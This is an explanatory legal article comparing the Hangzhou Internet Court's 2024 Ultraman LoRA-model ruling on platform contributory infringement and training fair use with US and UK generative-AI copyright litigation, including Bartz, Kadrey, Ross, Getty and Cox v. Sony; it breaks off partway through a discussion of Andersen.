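# The Hangzhou Internet Court's generative-AI rulings compared with US and UK copyright litigation

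## The Hangzhou case and the Western lawsuits it is compared with

Generative AI models learn to produce text or pictures from very large collections of existing works, many of them in copyright. Copyright owners have objected both to the copying involved in training and to output that closely resembles their works, such as a picture of a recognisable film character. On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court, in eastern China, ruled on a dispute about output. It held an AI platform liable for helping its users to infringe copyright in Ultraman, the giant hero of a Japanese science-fiction franchise. It also remarked in passing that training a model on protected works may be fair use, meaning use that needs no licence. Lawyers and scholars have since compared the ruling with lawsuits in the UK and the US, where a picture agency, artists, authors and film studios have sued AI companies.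 The courts were seldom deciding the same question, so the comparison has to start with the question before each court.

### The court

The Hangzhou Internet Court, China's first internet court, opened in August 2017, and courts in Beijing and Guangzhou followed in September 2018, as Xinhua's *Internet courts in Beijing, Guangzhou to start operation this month* (2018) reported. The three specialise in disputes that arise online, including those over e-commerce and copyright infringement, according to China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025). An internet court hears first-instance cases that would otherwise go to a basic-level people's court, the lowest tier of the Chinese system, and appeals normally go to the intermediate people's court of the same city.

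The Hangzhou Internet Court's judgments do not bind other courts the way a higher court's precedent does in the UK or the US. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest, selects a small number of "guiding cases" that other courts must take into account, and the rest of the case law serves as reference material. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Chinese courts also publish "typical cases" as non-binding models. The contrast with the US is smaller at trial level, because one federal district judge's ruling does not bind other district judges.

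The Hangzhou ruling has had more attention than its rank would suggest. On 21 April 2025 the Supreme People's Court released its annual report on legal issues in intellectual property cases. Panawell & Partners' *Extract Of Annual Report On Issues Of Law Application By Nationwide Courts* (2025) shows that the report included the case among the 43 issues it drew from 2024 decisions. Inclusion brings a ruling to other judges' notice but does not make it a guiding case.

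The Hangzhou Internet Court would probably not hear the same dispute if someone filed it today. From 1 November 2025 the Supreme People's Court took disputes over copyright in works published online away from the internet courts and left them to other local courts. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025) translates the new rules and the reason given for them, which was to keep the internet courts for "new, cutting-edge, and complex online cases". ("Probably", because a provincial high court may still assign them other kinds of online case with the Supreme People's Court's approval.)

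### Base models and LoRA models

Much of the later legal argument depends on how the technology works. A base model is a large general image generator, such as Stable Diffusion. It typically starts from random visual noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Everything it has learned is stored in its model weights, a very large set of numbers arranged in grids. The same prompt produces different pictures from different starting noise. If the prompt asks for a character that was rare in the training data, the pictures may not look much like that character.

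Retraining all the weights would teach the model the character, at some expense. Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the weights as they are and learns a small correction to them. Take one grid of weights, W, with d rows and k columns. The method freezes W and trains two thin grids: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r (the "rank") is a small number. Multiplied together, B and A make a grid of the same shape as W, and the model then runs with

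W′ = W + αBA

where α sets how strongly the correction applies. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, full retraining would adjust a million numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 16,000 between them. A few pictures of one character can be enough to train so small a correction, and the user can save the result as a separate file and pass it to other people.

That file is a LoRA model, which can generate images only when combined with a compatible base model. It contains numbers, not the pictures that the user trained it on, but it makes the base model reliably produce one particular character in whatever pose or background the user requests. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which describes both Hangzhou judgments in some detail, says one key factor for the first court was that images made with the Ultraman LoRA model kept the character's features every time, while ordinary AI images are random and hard to predict.

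### The facts of the Hangzhou Ultraman case

A case summary by another law firm, CMS, names the claimant as Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd., which holds rights in the character, and the defendant as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd. Early English accounts of the court's notice left both parties unnamed or guessed who they were, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* names the claimant as Tsuburaya Productions, the Japanese studio behind Ultraman.

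The defendant ran a platform that generated images from text or other images and let users train models online. Chen (2025), in *News Release*, translates the platform's Chinese name literally as "Tentacle AI". The company adapted its base models from third parties' open-source models. It earned money from memberships and points, and it rewarded users who published models, shared links or invited friends.

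Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe how users made and used Ultraman models on the platform. A user chose the option to create a model, uploaded pictures of Ultraman, picked a base model, adjusted the settings and ran the training. This produced an Ultraman LoRA model, with a cover picture and samples that looked substantially like the character. The user could then publish the model or share it by link. Other users selected a base model, applied the Ultraman LoRA model to it and typed a prompt to generate pictures substantially similar to Ultraman. They could download, publish or share these pictures. Such images and models appeared on the platform's homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

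The user supplied the pictures and started the training, while the platform provided the base model, the training tool and a place to display the results. "Training" therefore means something different here than in the Western suits. In the Hangzhou case, a user made a small add-on to an existing model, whereas the Western suits concern companies that built their own large models from millions of works or more.

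It also mattered that the platform's user agreement said it would not review what users uploaded and published. After the claimant sued, the platform blocked Ultraman content and began checking for intellectual property problems in the background, which mattered because it showed that the platform could have done so earlier.

### Claims, judgment and appeal

The claimant argued mainly that the platform had infringed the right to communicate works over information networks by putting the images and models online. This is the owner's exclusive right under Chinese law to make a work available online. The claimant also alleged unfair competition under a separate statute against dishonest business conduct. According to CMS, the claimant sought an end to the training and publishing of Ultraman models, deletion of all related models, images, materials and data, a block on the character and its keywords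 across the platform, and RMB 300,000 for losses and legal expenses.

The company argued that it provided a neutral tool with many lawful uses and that users had supplied every Ultraman picture. It pointed to the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement and its system for removing material on request. On these grounds it claimed the "safe harbour", which protects a service provider from liability for what users post if the provider meets certain conditions.

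The court found no direct infringement because there was no evidence that the platform had supplied the infringing works, alone or jointly with users. It did find contributory infringement, because the platform should have known what its users were doing and had not taken reasonable precautions. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, which summarises the court's notice, reports an award of RMB 30,000 (about USD 4,200). The award is a tenth of the amount claimed and covers both the claimant's losses and its reasonable expenses.

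The court ordered less than the claimant had asked for. According to Ma and colleagues, the platform had to delete the infringing Ultraman pictures and LoRA models already published, stop offering those LoRA models for release or use, and take measures to prevent infringement. The court would not order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman. Chen explains that users might lawfully use the character for study, research or their own enjoyment, so not all of that material infringed. Because the court had found for the claimant on copyright, it saw no need to rule on unfair competition.

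The claimant appealed, although it had won. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment and, by Hogan Lovells's account, spent most of its reasoning on unfair competition. The claimant had pointed to 18 images and models that bore a deceptive resemblance to Ultraman. The court held that a complaint founded on copyright belongs under the Copyright Law, and that the unfair competition statute should not be used to judge the same acts again. It also rejected the suggestion that the platform had set out to train models on Ultraman, since Ultraman material emerged only when particular users supplied Ultraman pictures and text. It found that the evidence did not show bad faith, and it counted the measures the platform took after being sued in the platform's favour, although the first court had treated them as proof that the platform could have acted sooner.

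Published accounts differ on some of the dates. CMS gives the fullest set: filing on 20 February 2024, judgment on 25 September, an appeal filed on 28 October and the appeal judgment on 30 December. The court did not publicise the case until 10 February 2025, which Digital Policy Alert treats as the date of the ruling. Song and Wang date the appeal judgment to 20 December 2024, but 30 December is better supported. Hogan Lovells, Ma and colleagues, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also give that date. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Intellectual Property 2026*, list it with the appeal's case number, (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong No 10332.

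### The Western lawsuits

In the British case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty sued the London company behind Stable Diffusion in the High Court in 2023. Getty alleged that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train the model and that some of the model's output reproduced Getty's images and watermarks.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies in a federal court in California, also in 2023. They allege that the companies used their artwork without permission to build image generators that can imitate it.

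The lawsuit with facts closest to the Hangzhou case is Disney and Universal's suit against Midjourney, filed in Los Angeles in June 2025. The studios allege that subscribers can generate pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions with a short prompt, and that Midjourney trained its model on the studios' works.

Two further American cases concern books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude for copying their books, some from pirate sites, and using them to train its models. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors including the novelist Richard Kadrey sued Facebook's parent company for training its Llama models on books it had taken from similar sites. *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these two cases, which concern a developer's use of text, with the Hangzhou ruling, which concerns pictures made by a platform's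 customers.

The Hangzhou ruling is easy to confuse with an earlier Ultraman ruling, which the Guangzhou Internet Court issued against a different platform on 8 February 2024, so readers should check which one a commentary discusses. The earlier ruling's text and an English translation are available as Guangzhou Internet Court (2024). Hogan Lovells notes that the same claimant brought both suits, and the Guangzhou case also concerned AI-generated images of Ultraman, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. But the Guangzhou case involved no user-trained LoRA model, and the court held the platform directly liable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken the warrior of light* (2024), an early commentary that links to an account of Getty's suit, is about the Guangzhou case. It appeared on 5 September 2024, twenty days before the Hangzhou judgment.

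The table shows which of three questions each court has answered. The entries for *Andersen* and the Midjourney suit give the position at the end of 2025. The Getty entry covers the High Court's November 2025 judgment, which decided only one copyright question, whether the trained model was itself an infringing copy.

| Case | May a developer train on protected works? | Who is liable for infringing output? | What precautions must a platform take? |
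|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Ultraman case | Passing remark only: it may be fair use | Answered: the platform, as a contributor | Answered: reasonable care, which it had not taken |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | Not answered: Getty dropped the claim during the trial | Not answered in copyright: Getty dropped this claim too | Not asked |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Not yet answered | Not yet answered | Not yet answered |
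| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | Not yet answered | Not yet answered | Not yet answered |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Answered in June 2025: fair use, but not for the pirated library | Not asked | Not asked |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Answered in June 2025: fair use, on the evidence these authors offered | Not part of the 2025 ruling | Not asked |

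## Whether training on protected works is allowed

The Hangzhou Internet Court discussed training only after finding the platform liable, in the remedies part of its judgment. It gave a general view on whether generative AI may learn from copyrighted works while explaining why it would not order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman.

### The Hangzhou passage

*给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (Cai and Qiu, 2026), a Chinese-law checklist for companies that train AI models, quotes the key part of the passage. The court reasoned that, in principle, generative AI uses earlier works to analyse their ideas, language and style and to extract rules and patterns, so that it can later create something new. It added that the system keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Training may therefore be fair use where there is no evidence that the AI is intended to use the work's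 original expression, that it has affected the work's normal use, or that it has unreasonably harmed the owner's lawful interests.

According to CMS, the court divided generative AI into four stages: data input, model training, generation of content and use of that content. It favoured a lenient standard for the first two and a stricter one for the others. The wording about evidence seems to leave the copyright owner to prove the harm, which may be difficult for an owner who cannot see what a developer trained on.

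The court also refused the wider order because, besides users' own lawful uses, the owner or its licensees might be using such pictures. That was arguably enough to make the claimant's request too broad. The court could have refused it without discussing how AI models learn, so the fair-use statement counts as a passing remark.

The remark also fits the facts badly. A user who trains an Ultraman LoRA model does so to reproduce Ultraman, a purpose that the court's first condition excludes. The court ordered the platform to delete the published LoRA models because they carried the original features of the character's design. A developer extracts general patterns from a mass of works when it builds a base model, but that was not in dispute here. Cai and Qiu, reviewing Chinese cases, similarly doubt that anyone can yet tell whether the same standards would apply to a developer that trains its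 own model on lawfully obtained works.

Chanhou Lou, a legal scholar at the University of Macau, reports in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* that the defendant never invoked Article 24, the clause of China's Copyright Law on permitted uses, and that the court raised the matter itself. On appeal, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court declined to comment on it. The claimant had appealed only on unfair competition, and the people who had used the Ultraman works were the platform's users, who were not defendants.

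### Article 24 and the 2011 opinion

Article 24 lists uses that need no licence, such as personal study and quotation. Its last item allows other uses only where a law or an administrative regulation provides for them. To qualify, a use must pass the three-step test, which requires that it be one of these special cases, that it not conflict with the normal use of the work, and that it not unreasonably harm the owner.

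Cai and Qiu argue that training fails at the first step because it is hard to fit under any of the listed uses and no law or regulation has added it. On this reading, a court would not reach the questions of normal use or harm. The Hangzhou court's conditions follow the second and third steps almost word for word, but it replaced the first with its own condition, that the AI should not aim to use the work's original expression.

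A 2011 Supreme People's Court opinion on intellectual property and cultural development offers a possible way round the list. Under its eighth article, judges may find fair use in special circumstances where technological innovation or commercial development really requires it. They are to consider the nature and purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the quantity and quality of what the user took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The use must still not conflict with the work's normal use or unreasonably harm the author. The four considerations closely resemble the American fair-use factors, and some Chinese scholars think the court borrowed them.

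Cai and Qiu explain that others read the opinion more narrowly. Under the same article of the opinion, judges must apply the statutory limitations and exceptions properly, so on this reading the four considerations may at most help a judge decide whether a use falls within a special case. The chronology somewhat favours this reading, because the legislature revised the statutory article in 2020, nine years after the opinion, and added the second and third steps without replacing the list with an open test.

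CMS calls the Hangzhou judgment "an important breakthrough" and China's first to find that training complies with fair use. Ma and colleagues also read the judgment as recognising data input and training as fair use and refusing to order the deletion of data for that reason. CMS is probably right that the judgment was the first, since Lou searched a Chinese case database and found no other decision that reasoned about AI and fair use at any length. But "breakthrough" is too strong for a conditional remark. The court did not need the remark to reach its result, the appeal court would not discuss it, and it concerned a kind of training that nobody had sued over.

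Cai and Qiu have the stronger argument on the statute. They accept that the court found training to be fair use, but observe that it did so outside the situations the law lists. Another court could reach the same result through the 2011 opinion, but it would have to explain how guidance from judges can widen a list that the legislature has since revised and left closed.

### The American rulings

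American judges do not face this obstacle. To decide whether a use is fair, they weigh four factors under section 107 of the US Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. The defendant must prove fair use.

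In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use. He found the use highly transformative because the model learned from the books to generate new text. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work, but they argued that the model would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write could lead to competing books, and said that copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

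EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that Alsup considered Anthropic's book collection separately from the training. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books to keep in a central library, and he held that this was not fair use. Drawing on this distinction, Cai and Qiu conclude that in China, training on illegally obtained works infringes copyright. The Hangzhou court's three conditions do not address where the works came from.

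Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He agreed that training was highly transformative but thought Alsup had paid too little attention to the market. He reasoned that a model that can generate endless books may reduce human authors' sales even if it never repeats their sentences. He expected this theory, called "market dilution", to defeat a fair-use defence in many cases. The authors suing Meta lost because they had barely argued it and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria added that his ruling meant only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful in general.

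The third ruling went against the AI company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the appeal court's opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, describes how Ross trained it. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from judgments. The contractor's drafters used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions and labelled the passages from "great" to "irrelevant". Ross then trained its system on the labelled memos. Ross's search engine answered users only with passages from judgments, which are not in copyright.

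Ross's customers never saw a headnote in its answers, yet Ross lost twice. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He found the use not transformative because Ross took the headnotes "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool" (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). He also found harm to the market, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) highlights his view that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough.

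Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought this reasoning was thin. Courts had previously allowed copying as an intermediate step, most famously in Google's book-scanning project, and Sag found little in the ruling to explain why Ross's copying was different. The closest the ruling came to an explanation was that Ross's search closely paralleled what Westlaw does with headnotes.

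The Third Circuit upheld Judge Bibas's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on 29 September 2026, in the first decision by a US appeals court on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with their owner. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision on fair use and on merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

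The decision's reach is uncertain. It binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large AI suits are. Ross's system was also not generative, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges took care to stress this. A chatbot trained on novels is a less obvious substitute for any one of them than Ross's search engine was for Westlaw. The comparison would be closer if a company trained a news chatbot on one newspaper's archive to win over that paper's subscribers.

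The rulings conflict most sharply over lost licence fees. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for training. They considered the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already requires a licence, which is what a fair-use case has to decide. The counterargument is that companies now buy such licences, so the market exists.

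Both positions are before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing about a dozen combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders by early November. Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in its brief that robust licensing markets exist and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* should not guide the court. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) answers that owners cannot control the market for a transformative use, that internet-scale licensing is impossible, and that market dilution is a speculative, collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against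 New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government also supports OpenAI.

Stein had not ruled by 11 November 2026. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company asked the court in April to rule that its training was fair use. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that the judge appeared open to that defence at a hearing in October. Later that month, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. Remarks at a hearing are a poor guide to the ruling. On 5 November, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

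### Getty and the imported model

The British court did not rule on whether training was lawful. UK copyright covers acts done in the UK, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its training claim after accepting that it had no evidence of training there. Both sides agreed that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in the US and had copied Getty's photographs to do so.

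Getty fell back on secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy with reason to know it is one. Under section 27(3) of the UK's copyright statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. Getty argued that the model weights were an article, that making them had involved copying its photographs, and that the same copying in the UK would have been unlawful. On that view, the weights could be an infringing copy even if they contained no photographs.

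Judge Joanna Smith accepted part of Getty's argument in November 2025, holding that an article can be intangible and that a download can count as an import. But she did not accept that something could be an infringing copy if it had never contained a copy, and the evidence was that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's works. Getty lost, apart from a limited finding on trade marks. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, contrasts the result with a Munich court's ruling, also in November 2025, that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. The German judges found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, which makes the two rulings easier to reconcile.

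The Hangzhou court took a different approach to model files when it ordered the platform to delete the Ultraman LoRA models. A LoRA model stores no pictures either, so on Smith's reasoning it might not be an infringing copy. The owner of the character would have a better argument than Getty, though, because a file that makes a base model produce Ultraman every time could be said to contain Ultraman in some form. (A Shanghai court has since held that training a LoRA model reproduces a work only if the model's output does.)

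Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Judgment appears to be pending. If Getty wins, a developer could train a model abroad, lawfully under that country's law, and still infringe by bringing the weights into the UK. If it loses, whether training in the UK is lawful will remain an open question, because no British court will have ruled on it.

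### Lou's comparison with *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Lou argues that Chinese and American courts are moving in the same direction despite their different statutes, and calls this "Develop-Fair Use". On this account, fair use is a tool for balancing two industries and has no fixed boundary. AI companies invoke it to develop their markets, while publishers develop their own, such as the market for training licences, partly to oppose fair use. Judges therefore look at the context of a use instead of checking it against a list, give most weight to its effect on competition, and may change their answer as the markets change.

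Some of this is persuasive. Neither country has passed a specific exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works), and both leave judges to decide case by case. The Hangzhou court and Alsup both treated gathering data separately from training. *Ross*, which Lou does not include in the comparison, arguably supports the thesis better than *Bartz* does, because the judges gave so much weight to Ross's aim of competing with Westlaw.

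Lou's doctrinal link between the two systems is weaker. Lou matches the second step of the Chinese test, normal use of the work, with the first American factor, the purpose and character of the use. But normal use concerns how the owner exploits the work, while the American factor concerns what the defendant does with it. The comparison also leaves out the first Chinese step, the special case, which Cai and Qiu think training fails. The Hangzhou court did speak of balancing innovation against protection, but its three conditions do not require a judge to define a market or measure competition in one, which is a requirement Lou adds.

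The American rulings on training also carry more weight than the Hangzhou court's. Alsup and Chhabria decided whether developers had lawfully trained their own models, on evidence both sides had gathered for that purpose. The Hangzhou court only remarked on training in a case about a platform's customers. Market dilution, the American idea on which Lou relies most, has a similar weakness, because Chhabria endorsed it in a case that the plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence.

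The two systems may be most alike in how they treat evidence. An American defendant has to establish fair use, whereas the Hangzhou court presumed training acceptable until someone showed otherwise. Yet the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they had not shown that Meta's model was hurting the market for their books, and a Chinese owner who could show such harm could argue that the Hangzhou court's third condition was not met.

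## Who answers for infringing output, and what a platform must do

The Hangzhou court ruled on who is responsible when a platform's users make and publish infringing pictures, and it explained its reasoning in detail.

### How the Hangzhou court found fault

The platform's users infringed directly by putting Ultraman models and pictures online. The court found that the platform itself had not infringed directly, which left contributory infringement. In China that requires fault, so the platform was liable only if it knew, or should have known, what its users were doing and failed to take the necessary measures.

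According to China IP Law Update, the court held that the platform did not necessarily have to review users' training pictures in advance or check the spread of what users generated. The platform was at fault only if it should have noticed this particular infringement.

The kind of service affected how much the company could be expected to notice. A developer that releases an open-source model supplies a general tool and may never see what people make with it. The Hangzhou company adapted such models to particular uses, dealt directly with users and made money from the results. Given its business model and the cost of prevention, the court thought the company should understand what people do with its service.

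The court also held the company's income against it, concluding from the membership fees and the rewards for publishing models that the company profited directly from the creative services on its platform. This is one of the weaker steps in the judgment. A 2012 Supreme People's Court interpretation on online infringement imposes a higher duty of care on providers that profit directly from works their users post, but it does not count general advertising and service fees as direct profit. A membership fee looks much like a general service fee. The rewards are better evidence, although the company offered them for models in general, not specifically for Ultraman models.

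Ultraman is famous, and the infringement was easy to see. Anyone at the company who looked at the homepage or under the "IP Works" heading would have seen the character.

The most original part of the court's reasoning is its conclusion that the reliability of LoRA models made the infringement easier for the platform to identify and stop. Other users could also apply a published model repeatedly, so the platform should have foreseen that one upload could lead to a great many infringing pictures.

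The court then considered what precautions were reasonable given the technology of the time. It treated the measures the platform took after the lawsuit as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. That is a fair inference about what was possible, but it may make platforms hesitate to fix problems while a lawsuit is pending. American courts generally refuse to treat later precautions as evidence of fault, though they may accept them as evidence that a precaution was feasible.

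The user agreement did not protect the company from liability, and the court counted the agreement's no-review clause against it. The court also accepted that the platform had no general duty to review uploads, which is in some tension with its criticism of the clause. The two positions are consistent if the court objected to the platform ignoring obvious infringement, because a platform cannot excuse that by stating in advance that it will not review uploads.

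The company's system for removing material on request did not help either. Hogan Lovells reports that the evidence did not clearly show that the site had a complaint channel in a reasonably obvious place. Even a prominent channel might not have been enough, because notice-and-takedown mainly protects a host that has no reason to know of an infringement until someone reports it, and the court had found that this platform should have known already.

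Ma and colleagues list the precautions that Chinese courts look for, including complaint systems, user agreements that encourage respect for intellectual property, blocked prompts and keyword filters. They add that a provider may also meet its duty by showing that the infringement was hard to identify. The Hangzhou platform could probably have met its duty with little effort, by filtering the word "Ultraman" and removing the character from its homepage.

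### What *Cox v. Sony* requires

An American court could not find contributory infringement on this reasoning today, because the U.S. Supreme Court changed the law in March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices that linked its subscribers' connections to illegal copying. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts but, by Sony's count, terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

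All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this in only two ways. The first is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts. The file-sharing companies in the 2005 *Grokster* case did this by marketing their software as a tool for infringement. The second is to show that the service is "tailored to infringement", with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. In 1984 the Court found that the Betamax video recorder did have such a use, because people could lawfully record programmes to watch later.

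Under *Cox*, a provider is not liable merely because it knows its customers are infringing and does too little about it. The Hangzhou court held only that the platform should have known about the infringement. The Chinese test is therefore broader and works much like a negligence rule. It covers a platform that was unaware of infringement it should have noticed, and it does not require the platform to have wanted anyone to infringe.

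The two countries used to be closer. In April 2025, a federal judge let newspapers pursue contributory infringement claims over ChatGPT's output, partly because the defendants had "actual or constructive knowledge" of users' infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). Constructive knowledge is what a defendant should have known. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority in *Cox* seemingly rejected the older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough. The newspapers dropped the claims that relied on that standard. They then tried to add a new theory against Microsoft, but the judge refused, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

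Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting proof of intent to two methods. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, a general doctrine that requires intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. Even under her approach, showing that a company should have known about infringement would not be enough.

Sotomayor also warned that the decision makes the American safe harbour obsolete for internet providers. The safe harbour protects providers from liability if they cut off repeat infringers, but after *Cox* they face little liability anyway. Thomas replied that the statute creates only defences, and that failing to qualify for them does not count against a provider. In Hangzhou, by contrast, the finding that the platform should have known of the infringement both disqualified it from the safe harbour and established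 its fault.

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, a separate American rule for a defendant that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The copyright owner does not have to prove that the defendant knew about the infringement or intended it.

Some contributory claims have also survived. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit by authors against the chip company NVIDIA, which allegedly gave customers small programs for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its AI toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the download programs separately and found it plausible that they had none. In another case, a photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The judge let the claims proceed because Cox had at least tried to discourage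 infringement. That distinction looks fragile, given Thomas's view that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough for liability. Both judges ruled at an early stage, when they had to assume the allegations were true.

### The studios against Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls Midjourney's service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. The studios allege that the company used their characters in its marketing and ignored their requests to stop. They also say that it already had filters for violence and nudity, and could have rejected prompts naming their characters or screened the pictures before showing them. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* adds that Midjourney allegedly places many pictures of the characters on its public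 "Explore" page, much as the Hangzhou platform displayed Ultraman on its homepage.

The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself makes the infringing copies. In case Midjourney replies that its subscribers make them, the studios also claim secondary infringement, which in the US means liability for someone else's infringement. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) explains that this second claim relies on Midjourney's ability to keep the studios' works out of its training data and to control subscribers' prompts. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, and the court combined the two.

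In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim. It argued that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service, and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered in August that *Cox* does not rule out claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that they also said Midjourney had not addressed their theory of vicarious liability. Midjourney replied that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on other people's conduct.

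The motion was still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). A win for Midjourney would narrow the case but not end it, because the motion does not challenge the direct infringement claims. The studios' allegations about filters are much weaker since *Cox*, because a failure to prevent infringement does not prove intent, so their allegations about marketing now matter more.

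Another judge in the same federal court has already accepted a similar argument. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the Shanghai company MiniMax and a Singaporean affiliate over Hailuo AI, which generates pictures and short videos. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the defendants advertised Hailuo with AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. In May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld declined to dismiss the direct and secondary infringement claims. He found that this targeted advertising, if proved, would amount to affirmative steps to induce infringement.

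The ruling supports the studios' case against Midjourney, but the comparison depends on who promoted the characters. A company that pays for an advertisement featuring a character has plainly chosen to use it, while an "Explore" page that automatically shows subscribers' creations is weaker evidence that the company wants to encourage infringement.

### The artists' claims in *Andersen*

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, the AI company Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their first complaint, leaving only a direct infringement claim that Stability had copied artworks for training. The artists then amended the complaint.

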